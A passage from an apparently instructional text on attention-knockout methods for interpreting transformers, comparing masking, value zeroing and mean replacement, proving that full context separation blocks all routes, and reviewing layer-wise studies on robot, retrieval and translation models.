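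Wahba and colleagues use the formula to estimate the effect of a block without running it. They want to know which heads matter when a vision-language model names an object in an image, and testing a thousand heads one at a time for every word would take too long. For each head, they estimate how much blocking the set R would lower the word's logit, read off at that head's own layer, as

Σ_{j∈R} A_j(G_j − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ_{j∈R} A_j)

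Here G_j is the derivative of the logit with respect to the weight on token j, and Ḡ is the average of these derivatives, weighted by the original attention weights. Subtracting Ḡ accounts for the attention that the other tokens gain. If the output of the three-token row were the logit, the derivatives would be 4, 1 and 0 and their average 1.1, so the estimate would be 0.2 × 2.9 / 0.8 = 0.725. This estimate would be exact because the output is linear in the weights.

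In six models, the estimates ranked the heads almost exactly as blocking each head individually did, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.999. Wahba and colleagues then blocked the highest-ranked heads together. On captions for one set of photographs, this lowered the log-probability of the object's name by 0.53 to 1.75, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads changed it by at most 0.04. Blocking the heads that attended most to the image had, on average, at most 37 percent of the effect of blocking the highest-ranked heads.

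### Other ways to remove the source

Value zeroing, like masking, stops a receiver from using a source. It keeps all the attention weights but replaces the source's value vector with zeros. In the example, this gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses value zeroing rather than removing a token's vector from a layer's input, because removing it would also change the token's query and key, and therefore the attention pattern being measured.

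Within one head, the masked output is the zeroed output divided by 1 − a, or 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The two outputs point in the same direction and differ only in length. But each head has its own a, so the sums across heads can differ in direction too.

Value zeroing sets the source's value vector to zero in a layer, which hides the source from every token that attends to it there, including any relays. To hide it from the receiver alone, one can instead set the receiver's attention weights on the source to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the other weights. This has the same effect on the receiver's attention output in that layer.

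A third method replaces the source's value with the mean value from many other prompts. With a mean of 2, the example gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. The receiver still gets the information that any text in that position would supply, such as the presence of a document, and loses only what is specific to this text. The result depends on which prompts are averaged. The mean of many vectors can also be shorter than any of them and unlike any the model normally processes. An alternative is to use the value from a single other input, rescaled to the original value's length.

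The fourth method sends the blocked attention to the first token of the prompt, which is often an attention sink. To show this, we add an opening token to the example, with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0. The weights of the other three tokens shrink to 0.08, 0.12 and 0.2. The receiver is the last token, and the source is still the token with a value of 4.

| Intervention | Output, original row | Output with an opening token |
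|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| Mask the source | 0.375 | 0.130 |
| Zero the source's value | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Replace the source's value with a mean of 2 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Keep only the first and current tokens | – | 0 |

With an opening token, masking and zeroing give nearly the same result because most of the freed weight goes to the opening token, which contributes nothing. Moving all of the source's 0.08 weight to the opening token would give exactly 0.12, the same as zeroing. The intervention in the last row of the table is much larger because it also removes the token with a value of 1.

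The choice of method can change the conclusion. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared three methods in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In simulation, they edited the first input token, which behaves like an attention sink. Over 250 episodes, zeroing the token's value raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points. Masking the token raised the rate by 3.6 points, which could be chance, and replacing its value with the one from another task made no difference. In a second run, zeroing raised the rate by 6.0 points. Zheng and colleagues have no explanation for the gain.

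Averaged over layers, masking the opening token changed the output of the attention step by 5.67 and zeroing changed it by 2.96, but zeroing changed the robot's final action more in all 15 starting situations tested. The size of the immediate change therefore didn't predict which intervention would affect the action more. Masking's larger immediate effect makes sense given the formulas. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 of the weight goes to tokens with an average value of 2. The normal output is 0.29. Zeroing lowers it to 0.2, but masking raises it to 2 because it rescales the remaining weight to 1. Zheng and colleagues had to leave out rows where the opening token held nearly all the weight, because the rescaling became numerically unstable.

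They also edited tokens that stand for the robot's planned actions. Masking or zeroing the first and last of these changed success by less than 4 points, while replacing the direction of their values with the direction from another situation lowered it by 3.2 to 7.2 points. The same replacement on two tokens near the start of the plan lowered success by 28.4 points. Zheng and colleagues explain that masking and zeroing test whether the model needs to read the value, while replacement tests whether a mismatched value does harm. A mismatched value can do more harm than a missing one, so a large effect from replacement does not prove that the model needs the source.

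Masking is the natural choice for most tests of context because it shows what the receiver does when it cannot attend to the source, and it needs no reference data. It assumes that attending more strongly to the other tokens is harmless, which is doubtful when the source holds much of the attention weight. In that case, zeroing is a useful second test, though it assumes that the model still works normally with a smaller attention output. Mean replacement is suited to testing the effect of a document's content rather than its presence. If two methods disagree, it is best to report both results.

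### Keeping only the first and current tokens

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, use the fourth method to switch off whole attention layers. They let the current token attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt, which they note is the same in code as blocking all other tokens. They chose this method so that the model could still "function in a relatively reasonable domain". They reason that heads attend to the sink by default, so the block puts them in a state that is already normal for the model.

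As support, they report that in six models the last token of the prompt already gave these two tokens between 63.9 and 79.5 percent of its attention, averaged over all layers, heads and prompts. But this average may hide the heads that matter most. A head that fetches information from the prompt might give the two tokens only 5 percent of its attention, and the block would then multiply their weights by 20.

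Zhou and colleagues used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is", and blocked attention in this way from a chosen layer to the last. With the best starting layer, accuracy rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral-7B. They picked that layer using the same prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat too high, but the models clearly kept working. Skipping the later layers altogether helped less, raising accuracy to 53.6 percent in Llama and 61.6 percent in Mistral.

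This method works well for testing whether a layer needs to move any information to a position. It is less suitable for testing the effect of one document, because it also hides the question, the instructions and every token that relays information.

### Checking that the code works

A mask that never reaches the model gives the same result as a context that doesn't matter, so the code needs testing before any real experiment. A prompt of 10 to 20 tokens is enough for this test and short enough to print all the attention weights.

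Running the model first with a block that contains only zeros tests the added code. The logits should match those of an unmodified run, apart from rounding. If they don't, the code has changed something else, often by removing the causal mask.

The next check is to block a few edges and inspect the weights in the first blocked layer. The blocked entries should be exactly zero, every row should still sum to one, and the remaining weights in the receiver's rows should match the formula A_k/(1 − Σ A_j). All other rows should be the same as before, because the hidden states entering this layer have not changed. In later layers, other rows may legitimately change if their tokens can attend to the receiver. In a decoder, though, the positions before the first receiver should stay the same through to the output.

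The next check is to block enough attention that the output must change, for example by preventing the last position in every layer from attending to anything but itself and the first token. If the logits barely change, the mask is not reaching the attention computation.

The direction of the block needs a separate test. In a decoder, blocking an earlier token from attending to a later one should change nothing. If it does change the output, and blocking the later token from attending to the earlier one does not, the mask's rows and columns are swapped.

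### Why fast attention code may ignore the mask

Most models now use fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention, GPU programs that compute the scores, the softmax and the average in one go. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the documentation for a widely used model library, lists several implementations and the `attn_implementation` argument that selects one. According to Hugging Face, they all perform the same computation in principle, but the optimised ones rearrange it to use less memory.

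Attention implementations do not all accept the same masks. The basic one, "eager", adds a matrix of numbers to the scores, as in the pseudocode. FlashAttention builds the causal pattern inside the kernel, and the library's version accepts only a list of padding tokens. According to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *I wonder, what is SDPA backend support matrix for custom attn_mask?*, two other kernels support custom masks on Nvidia GPUs. A second thread, *Causal masking hint*, describes a fast path in PyTorch that discards a mask passed by hand and applies its own causal mask. This path also cannot return the attention weights, so users cannot inspect them to find the problem.

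The causal mask can also disappear. *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions*, a change to Hugging Face's documentation, warns that if a user registers a custom attention function without a matching mask function, the library passes no mask and every token can attend to later tokens. The contributor who wrote the warning had run into this in their own project. PyTorch's `torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention` accepts either a custom mask or a switch for causal masking, and raises an error if a user sets both. A custom mask for a decoder therefore has to include the causal pattern.

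The meaning of the entries varies too. In that function, True in a true/false mask means the reader may read the token, but in PyTorch's older multi-head attention module it means the opposite, as *Initial private SDP interface and naive composite impl* notes. With a numerical mask, the common mistake is to write 1 for "keep" and 0 for "block". This blocks nothing, because the model adds these numbers to the scores. Adding 0 leaves a score unchanged, and adding 1 multiplies the token's share before normalisation by about 2.7.

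It is easiest to develop the test with the basic implementation, which shows all the attention weights, and switch to a faster one only if it gives the same results on short prompts. The results will rarely match to the last digit, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals. Even a single kernel can give different results between runs. Zheng and colleagues ran the same unmodified robot policy twice with the same random seeds and found that one run succeeded and the other failed in 7 to 11 percent of episodes, because the GPU did not always add the attention terms in the same order.

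The normal and blocked runs should use the same implementation, numerical precision and batch size. Running the normal prompt twice gives a rough idea of how much the logits vary without blocking. If blocking changes them by no more than that, the change is not evidence that the blocked attention matters.

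## Testing whether the context influences the output at all

Blocking attention can test whether the answer position attends to the context directly, or whether information from the context reaches the answer by any route. The two tests need different masks. Blocking only direct attention may leave the answer unchanged even when it depends entirely on the context, because the answer position can still get the information from the question tokens.

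To test direct reads, the experimenter blocks only the answer position from reading the context. To test all routes, the experimenter blocks every token outside the context from reading it, in every layer and every head. This is full separation. In the earlier pseudocode, it means choosing all layers and heads and changing one line:

```
receivers = [i for i in positions if group[i] != "context"]
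```

In a decoder, the causal mask already stops tokens before the context from attending to it, so blocking attention to the context affects only the tokens after it. The context tokens can still attend to each other and to the text before them, because nothing they compute can reach tokens outside the context.

Cutting a token's attention to earlier text only approximates removing that text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this approximation to estimate how much one step in a model's written reasoning contributed to a later token. If the step had never been there, the steps in between would have had different keys and values. The paper acknowledges this difference but neglects it as a second-order effect.

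### What each cut leaves in the three-token example

In the example with a context C, a relay R and a question Q, rollout attributed 0.2125 of Q to C. Of that share, 0.1 came from reading C in layer 2, 0.075 from reading it in layer 1, and 0.0375 through R. If the other weights stay fixed, a cut removes exactly the routes that use the blocked edge, so blocking Q from reading C directly in both layers would miss the 0.0375 that came through R.

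| Blocked edges | Q's remaining share from C |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2125 |
| Q reading C in layer 1 | 0.1375 |
| Q reading C in layer 2 | 0.1125 |
| Q reading C in both layers | 0.0375 |
| Q and R reading C in both layers | 0 |

Blocking Q's attention to C only in layer 2 removes less than half of the share, because Q still has the information it received from C in layer 1. Blocking it in both layers leaves only the part relayed through R, and renormalisation would raise that part to 0.0469. The share falls to zero only when R's attention to C is blocked too.

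The relay carries little here because the model has only two layers. With 32 layers of the same weights, Q's share from C is 0.999. Blocking Q from reading C in all 32 layers would still leave a share of 0.60 if the other weights stayed fixed, or 0.995 if they were renormalised. Rollout exaggerates the share of early tokens, so real models may behave quite differently, but the calculation gives reason not to assume that the indirect routes are small.

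### Why full separation closes every route

If no token outside the context attends to a context token in any layer or head, then the hidden states of the tokens outside the context depend only on those tokens and their positions. This follows by induction over the layers.

Before the first layer, each hidden state is an embedding that depends on its token and, in some models, the token's position, so the claim holds.

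Now suppose the claim holds for the hidden states entering some layer, and take a token i outside the context. Its query comes from its own hidden state and position. The keys and values that it can read all come from tokens outside the context. With C for the set of context positions, the output of one head at i is

Σ_{j∉C} exp(s_ij) v_j / Σ_{j∉C} exp(s_ij)

where s_ij is the score, including any causal mask, and v_j is the value. By assumption, nothing in this expression depends on the context tokens. The MLP, the normalisation and the residual addition work on each position separately, so the claim also holds for the hidden states leaving the layer. Repeating the step for each layer carries it to the last one, where the model computes the logits.

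Blocking the context completely requires removing its scores from both the numerator and the denominator of the attention softmax. Value zeroing leaves those scores in the denominator, so even zeroing in every layer does not fully isolate the output from the context.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use the same argument in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* to define token removal. They show that masking a token in every head and layer gives the other tokens the hidden states they would have had if that token were missing from the prompt and their position numbers were unchanged. As in any knockout, every row must keep at least one open entry.

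The result gives two tests of the code. First, with the mask on, replacing the context with any other text of the same number of tokens must leave the logits unchanged, apart from rounding. This test needs two texts that produce clearly different outputs without the mask, because otherwise a broken mask would pass too. Second, the masked run must match a run in which the experimenter deletes the context and the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers.

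### What can still get through

The proof allows the output to depend on token positions, so the length of the context can still affect it. A 500-token document puts the question 300 positions further from the opening instructions than a 200-token document does. Comparing contexts of different lengths can reveal this effect, but swapping contexts of equal length cannot. Giving the later tokens the same position numbers regardless of context length removes the difference.

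Information from the context can also get past the mask if the software computed some hidden states before the experimenter set it. The cached keys and values of the question tokens may already contain that information, and *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) suggests that such a cache can support retrieval even after the original tokens have left the attention window.

A third possibility is that the mask does not cover every part of the model. Some models alternate between layers that read the whole prompt and layers that read only nearby tokens, and the software may build a separate mask for each kind. Recurrent layers need a different intervention. Even an MLP can be a problem in some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small networks. If each network accepts only a limited number of tokens, context tokens can take up places that later tokens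 would have used.

Finally, the text outside the context may repeat part of it. A question that quotes the document, or a title that the experimenter labelled as an instruction, gives the model some of the same information. The mask then works properly, but the groups are wrong. The equal-length swap will not reveal this error unless the experimenter also changes the quotation, so the only way to find it is to read the whole prompt with its labels.

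### Isolating one block of text

In *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) study sparse attention, which saves computation by skipping blocks of the prompt. They ran what amounts to an equal-length swap with and without separation, to see what happens to a block's influence when attention no longer connects it to the rest of the prompt.

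Each prompt contained three "cards" of 128 tokens, made almost entirely of whitespace. One card had the label of the correct answer at a fixed position, one had the label of a wrong answer there, and one had only filler. Replacing the wrong label with filler changed one token and kept the length the same. Ren and colleagues measured the log-probability of the wrong answer minus that of the correct one.

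They ran the test on Qwen3-8B with a task that asks for the value stored under a given key. With ordinary attention, the wrong label raised the margin by 4.48 logits (95 percent confidence interval 4.10 to 4.87). They then blocked all attention between the card and the rest of the prompt, in both directions, but let the card's tokens attend to each other. The effect of the label fell below 0.0001 logits in all 1,536 combinations of 64 items, four ways of assigning labels to answers and six card orders.

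In a standard transformer, the label can only work through attention between blocks, so by the proof, masking that attention gives the same zero for any model and any text. Ren and colleagues present the collapse as direct evidence that the label works this way, but it is more useful as an example of a good mask test. The 4.48 logits show that the swap was strong enough to expose a leak, and the masked runs show that there was none. Blocking the card from reading the other tokens was unnecessary, since only attention to the card can carry its label out.

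### Hiding a robot's instructions

The two masks can lead to opposite conclusions in a real task. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, the robot model from the earlier comparison of masking and zeroing, on four sets of simulated LIBERO tasks to find out whether its actions depend on the images, the written instruction or both. In π0.5, image and text tokens can read each other, and action tokens can read both.

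One mask stopped the action tokens from attending to the text tokens. Another stopped the image and text tokens from attending to each other. The table shows the percentage of 200 attempts that succeeded on each set of tasks, with the masks applied in all layers.

| Blocked attention | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
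| Between images and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Both | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

On the Goal tasks, blocking the direct read made no difference, but success fell to 10.5 percent when Shi and colleagues also blocked the exchange between images and text. The ten tasks use the same scene and differ in what the robot has to do, so a robot with no information from the instruction would do the right task about one time in ten. The instruction had therefore almost certainly reached the actions through the image tokens when only the direct read was blocked. Someone who ran only the first test might wrongly conclude that the robot ignores its instructions.

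The combined mask comes close to separating the text completely. The separation may be incomplete because Shi and colleagues treat the tokens that mark the start of the prompt and the end of the instruction as their own group. If the image tokens could still attend to those markers, some information from the instruction could have reached the image tokens through them.

On LIBERO-10, blocking attention between images and text reduced success to zero, but blocking the direct read as well raised it to 71.5 percent. The robot could complete most of these tasks with both masks cutting off the text, so the drop to zero cannot have happened because the robot needed the information in the instruction. More likely, the text tokens had unusual hidden states because they were processed without the images, and reading them disrupted the actions. Blocking attention can therefore lower performance by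 disrupting the model's computation as well as by removing information it needs.

The direct cut on LIBERO-10 has a similar complication. Hiding only the words of the instruction from the actions left success at 86.0 percent, while hiding only the two markers lowered it to 57.5 percent. So the fall to 39.0 percent when all the text was hidden is weak evidence about the effect of the words themselves. The markers may have collected information from the instruction, or the action tokens may have used them as attention sinks.

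Shi and colleagues also tested OpenVLA, a decoder that reads the image before the instruction. Blocking the action tokens from reading the image lowered average success from 70.5 to 23.4 percent. Also removing access to the image while the model processed the prompt lowered success to zero, so the prompt tokens probably carried some of the remaining image information. The evidence is less clear than for the Goal tasks, because removing access during prompt processing alone also lowered success to zero.

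The paper describes attention knockout as a test of necessity under a particular intervention, and warns against equating the failures it causes with those that occur naturally. Its conclusion that language has a limited role in π0.5 is harder to reconcile with the Goal results, where language mattered even though the direct route from text to actions mattered little.

### Masking, deleting or replacing the text

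The simplest way to test whether a context affects the output is to delete it and run the model again. This needs no access to the attention code, so it is often the only option for models available only through a company's interface. It also gives the model a natural prompt. However, deletion shifts the later tokens to earlier positions and may make the tokeniser split the text differently at the join. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses masking instead to avoid these problems.

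Liaw and colleagues argue that full separation differs from deletion only in the position numbers, if the tokenisation stays the same. If the two give clearly different results, the experimenter should first check the mask, and then check whether the model is sensitive to the gap in positions.

A different kind of test replaces the context with other text of the same length. This keeps the positions fixed and shows what the original content contributes relative to the replacement, so the result depends on the replacement chosen. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out that every way of masking an input has a weakness, and that average or zero values can introduce artificial signals. Its own method replaces a word with a special mask token, which may be less neutral than it looks if the token was rare in the model's training data. Ordinary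 text avoids this problem but adds information of its own.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found that deletion and replacement gave very different results. The study tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages and adds them to the prompt. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects, for a total of 147 runs per condition.

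| Context | Correct answers | Refusals to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| None | 83.7% | 0% |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

The retrieved passages made the answers slightly worse when judged by deletion, but every correct answer depended on them when judged by replacement. The instructions explain most of the gap. When the prompt included passages, Fasolino told the model to answer only from them and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Without passages, this instruction made no sense, so the model could use what it had learned in training. Fasolino therefore warns that the 83.7 percent figure is not a strictly matched comparison.

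Masking the whole context would leave the instruction in place, so the model would probably refuse here as well, and the experimenter might mistake obedience to the instruction for a lack of knowledge. To tell these apart, it helps to record the probability of the correct answer along with the written reply, and to repeat the test with an instruction that permits both sources.

### Contexts that agree with what the model knows

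Suppose a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.95 as the location of the Space Needle, and a document confirming this raises it to 0.98. Full separation then lowers the log-probability of the answer by only 0.03. The model may have read the document closely, but the test can hardly show it because the model gives the same answer a high probability without the document.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) controlled what knowledge the models contained by training three of them on a set of cybersecurity texts. They then compared the scores that four methods gave to passages before and after the training. Three of the methods score a passage by how much removing it changes the log-probability of the response, and their scores shifted downwards after the training. Trinh and colleagues also adapted all four methods to predict whether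 the model already contained the knowledge in a passage. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

They regard the low scores as a failure of the methods, since a passage can support an answer that the model would give without it. But a score near zero may be correct if it is meant to measure whether the passage changed this particular output. It is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the model did not process it.

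This ambiguity affects an early study of retrieved text, *From RAGs to rich parameters*, by Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024). They used 1,209 factual statements with the last part missing, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and had GPT-4 write a context for each that contained the answer exactly once. Blocking attention from the last token to the answer in the context lowered the answer's probability by up to 20 percent in Llama-2 7B and 25 percent in Phi-2. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the question lowered it by less than 5 percent. They concluded that the models take a "shortcut", relying on the context and making little use of stored knowledge. A follow-up by Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reached the same conclusion.

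The knockouts show that the last token used the answer in the context. They are weaker evidence about stored knowledge, because the context and the model's memory both supported the same word. Most of that word's probability remained after the block, and it could have come from memory or from other tokens that had read the context. Wadhwa and colleagues also used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In 50 examples, the effect of the MLPs at the subject's last token was about five times smaller when the prompt included a context. The context seemed to reduce the model's normal recall, but the knockouts of the last token could not show how.

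Items in which the context contradicts the model's knowledge distinguish the influence of the two. If the document puts the Space Needle in Madrid, a rise in the probability of "Madrid" from 0.0001 to 0.9 increases its log-probability by 9.1. The best measure is usually the difference between the log-probabilities of "Madrid" and "Seattle", because it shows whether the context or the model's knowledge gained influence. When the mask fully blocks the context, this difference must be the same for the "Seattle" and "Madrid" versions of a document if they have the same number of tokens. The change in the difference from the masked to the normal run then gives the total influence of each version.

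Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, used this kind of item with models that accept both text and images. They built almost 38,000 pairs of known facts and contradicting statements about celebrities, buildings and artworks. For each model, they kept only cases where it could identify the person or object and recall the true fact without the contradiction. This step is essential because the statement conflicts with what the model learned in training only if the model learned the fact.

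Paraselli and colleagues then blocked the tokens of the name in the question from reading the context, starting with the first layer and gradually adding more. All three models shifted strongly towards the stored answer. Most of the shift disappeared when they replaced the MLP outputs at the name with those from the normal run. This suggests that reading the context at the name normally weakens the MLPs' recall of the stored fact, which fits the reduced MLP effect that Wadhwa and colleagues found. Blocking only the answer position from reading the context directly would miss this influence.

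Whether the question names its subject or shows a picture of it also matters. Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer about a building's country in 2.2 percent of cases when the question named the building and 83.0 percent when it showed a picture. Blocking attention from the picture's tokens to the context generally had only a small effect. Paraselli and colleagues attribute this to the extra layers the model needs to recognise the building, by which time the MLPs have already recalled the fact.

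Conflict items need careful writing. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, compares two earlier studies. Models ignored the contradicting passage about 47 percent of the time in one study and followed it about 96 percent of the time in the other. The first study replaced a name in an existing passage, often leaving details that fitted only the original name, while the second used fluent passages written for the purpose. Jeripity Venkata attributes the different results to how the passages were written, though the studies also used different models.

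In new tests with 450 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a contradicting sentence 99.1 percent of the time when the sentence appeared alone, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4 percent of the time. The rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent when the conversation already contained the model's own answer. Well-known facts were harder to override than obscure ones in this setting. Telling the models to use their own knowledge had a larger effect. It lowered the rate from nearly 100 percent to between 6 and 71 percent across five models. These tests measured behaviour without blocking attention, but they show how easily a change in the prompt can look like a change in the context's influence.

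*Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts have little effect when a task needs little stored knowledge, but do considerable harm when it needs a lot. Results from conflict items may therefore not carry over to summarising or translating a document. Even for factual questions, a contradicting document might trigger processing that an agreeing one does not, so it makes sense to test both. Documents with invented facts about invented people are a useful third kind, because the context is the model's only source for the answer.

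## Finding the layers in which the context is read

Full separation shows whether the context influences the output, but because it blocks every layer, it cannot show in which layers the other tokens read the context. To find out, researchers repeat the test with the block in only some of the layers and plot the effect against depth. They choose the layers in three main ways, depending on what they want to learn.

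### Windows, onward masking and masking up to a layer

A sliding window blocks a fixed number of consecutive layers, such as 10 to 14, and leaves the others open. Moving the window through the model shows in which layers a direct read matters.

Onward masking blocks the receiver's attention to the source in every layer from a chosen one to the last. If the output stays the same when the block starts at layer 15, the source information that the output depends on had reached the receiver by the end of layer 14.

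The third design blocks attention to the source in every layer from the first up to a chosen one. If the output stays the same when the block ends at layer 10, the model does not need to read the source in those layers, because it can still get the information in later layers.

Suppose the answer position in a 32-layer model can get a fact from a document only in layers 10, 11 and 12. The table shows which blocks would change the answer if reading in any one of these layers is enough, and which would change it if the model has to read in all three.

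| Design | Any one layer is enough | The model needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 1 layer | None | Centred on 10 to 12 |
| Window of 3 layers | Centred on 11 | Centred on 9 to 13 |
| Window of 9 layers | Centred on 8 to 14 | Centred on 6 to 16 |
| Onward masking | Starting at 10 or earlier | Starting at 12 or earlier |
| Masking up to a layer | Ending at 12 or later | Ending at 10 or later |

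If any one of the three layers is enough to read the context, blocking a single-layer window has no effect, because the other two make up for the blocked one. A nine-layer window detects the reading but locates it less precisely. In the last column, the three layers that read the context show up as eleven.

The other two designs have no width to choose, and together they can show whether the reading is redundant. Suppose we block layers 1 to 11 in one run and layers 12 to 32 in another. If neither block does harm, either group of layers can read the context alone. If both do harm, the model needs both groups. A sliding window cannot easily distinguish these cases because it leaves layers open on both sides.

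The two cumulative curves provide a check on the code. Masking from the first layer onward and masking up to the last layer both mask every layer, so the curves must have the same value at those two points.

Testing 1,000 prompts at 32 depths takes about 32,000 runs per design, but the cumulative designs can avoid about half the computation by reusing saved hidden states. A run that blocks attention from a given layer onward is identical to the normal run below that layer, so it can start from the normal run's saved states. When attention is blocked only up to a given layer, the run can start from the states saved at that layer in a run with every layer blocked.

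These results depend on which receivers are blocked. If only the answer position is blocked from reading the context, onward masking shows the layer after which that position no longer needs to read it directly. To conclude that the whole model no longer needs the context after some layer, the experimenter has to block the same receivers as in full separation.

### Sliding windows and factual recall

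The sliding-window design comes from Geva and colleagues, who used it on factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They selected prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They blocked the last position from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other tokens, using windows of nine of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and five of GPT-J's 28.

Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. The last position apparently first receives information about which fact about the subject is needed, and then gets the answer from the subject's hidden states.

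Geva and colleagues noticed that part of the effect came from blocking the first token of the prompt, which lowered the probability substantially whatever the token was. When they left it unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 percent. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other tokens shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5. The two peaks remained, so the order of events still held. The first token is often an attention sink, and only one of the compared groups can contain it, so it is safer to put it in its own group and leave it unblocked.

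Geva and colleagues also repeated the test with windows of 1 to 21 layers. The same two peaks appeared at every width except the single-layer window in GPT-2 XL, where the non-subject tokens had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that several layers process this information, as in the first column of the table. Wider windows block more edges and, as expected, produced larger drops, so effect sizes aren't comparable across widths.

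The windows of nine and five layers each cover just under a fifth of their model, which is a reasonable width to start with. Repeating the test with a narrower and a wider window shows whether a peak depends on the width. A nine-layer window centred on the first layer can block only five layers, so a smaller effect at the ends of the curve may simply reflect the smaller block. The window can also move more than one layer at a time, as in *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which moves a four-layer window through an encoder in steps of two.

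The same information may already have passed in a layer before the blocked window. Geva and colleagues block a range of layers for this reason, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A large drop therefore shows that the model relies on the blocked edges, but the receiver may still read information through them when the drop is small.

### Onward masking and translation

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) used onward masking to find the layer by which a model has worked out its task from examples. Their prompts contained five sentences with translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. The labels "Q:" and "A:" gave no hint of the task. From a chosen layer onwards, they blocked attention from the new sentence and the generated text to the examples. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

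In Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, the score levelled off when the block started at around layer 18 for English to French and layer 14 for French to English, so the examples were hardly needed after those layers. These numbers are approximate, since another passage of the preprint gives layers 13 to 15 for the Llama models. Sia and colleagues expected translation into English to need fewer layers to read the examples because English dominates the training data. The score levelled off at layers 15 to 20 of 30 in Bloom and around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo.

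The curves have three phases. If the block starts in the early layers, the score stays close to zero. As the start moves through the middle layers, the score climbs steeply, with jumps of more than 20 BLEU points. In the last phase, starting the block even later adds almost nothing. Sia and colleagues conclude that the model locates the task in the second phase and no longer needs the examples in the third.

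To test whether the models had stopped needing any of their input by then, rather than just the examples, the researchers also blocked attention to the entire input, including the sentence to translate, leaving only the generated text readable. The score then recovered only when the block started at much later layers, and in GPT-Neo and Llama-7B it never came close to normal. The models must therefore still have been reading something in the input after they had finished with the examples, most likely the sentence to translate. However, if the larger block also covered the first token, some of the drop in score may have come from losing the attention sink.

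The preprint also shows that testing one layer at a time can mislead. When Sia and colleagues removed all attention from a single layer, GPT-Neo translated almost normally if that layer was about layer 15 or later. But masking the examples from a given layer onward was harmless only if the masking started at around layer 25 or later. Between these two points, the model could do without attention in any one layer, but it still needed to read the examples in some of the layers.

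The published version, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, replaces Llama-7B with Llama-3.1-8B and finds similar points, around layer 16 for English to French and layer 13 for French to English. It also tests code generation, where StarCoder2, a model trained on code, plateaued around layer 19 in the 3B version and layers 20 to 23 in the 7B version. Llama 2 was poor at this task and improved only gradually as the block moved to later layers, with no clear turning point. The test therefore works best on tasks that the model can do well.

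If the model no longer needs the examples after layer r, it can drop them from the remaining layers. Sia and colleagues estimate the saving in computation as

(n − r)/n × k/(k + 1)

where n is the number of layers and k the number of examples. The second factor assumes that the new sentence and its translation are about as long as one example. With 32 layers, r = 14 and k = 5, the formula gives 47 percent. The paper reports this as 45 percent in one place and 50 percent in another. But layer 14 is slightly before the reported plateau for English to French. Waiting until layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B would save 42 percent, and waiting until layer 18 in Llama-7B would save 36 percent.

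Recognising a translation task requires very little information, mainly which language to write in. A long document can contain many details, and which one is relevant may not be clear until the model has processed the question or written part of the answer. The plateau for translation examples is therefore a poor guide to when a model can stop attending to a retrieved document.

### What upper layers still need from earlier tokens

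Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, reached a similar conclusion by changing what the current token could read. They worked with four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters and used four interventions, applied at different depths:

- Freezing copied the earlier tokens' hidden states at layer k to all higher layers, so these tokens underwent no further processing.
- Noise replaced the earlier tokens' states at layer k with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled the entries of each vector.
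- Swapping replaced the states for one word with those for another word from a different prompt.
- Skipping removed the attention step from layer k upwards.

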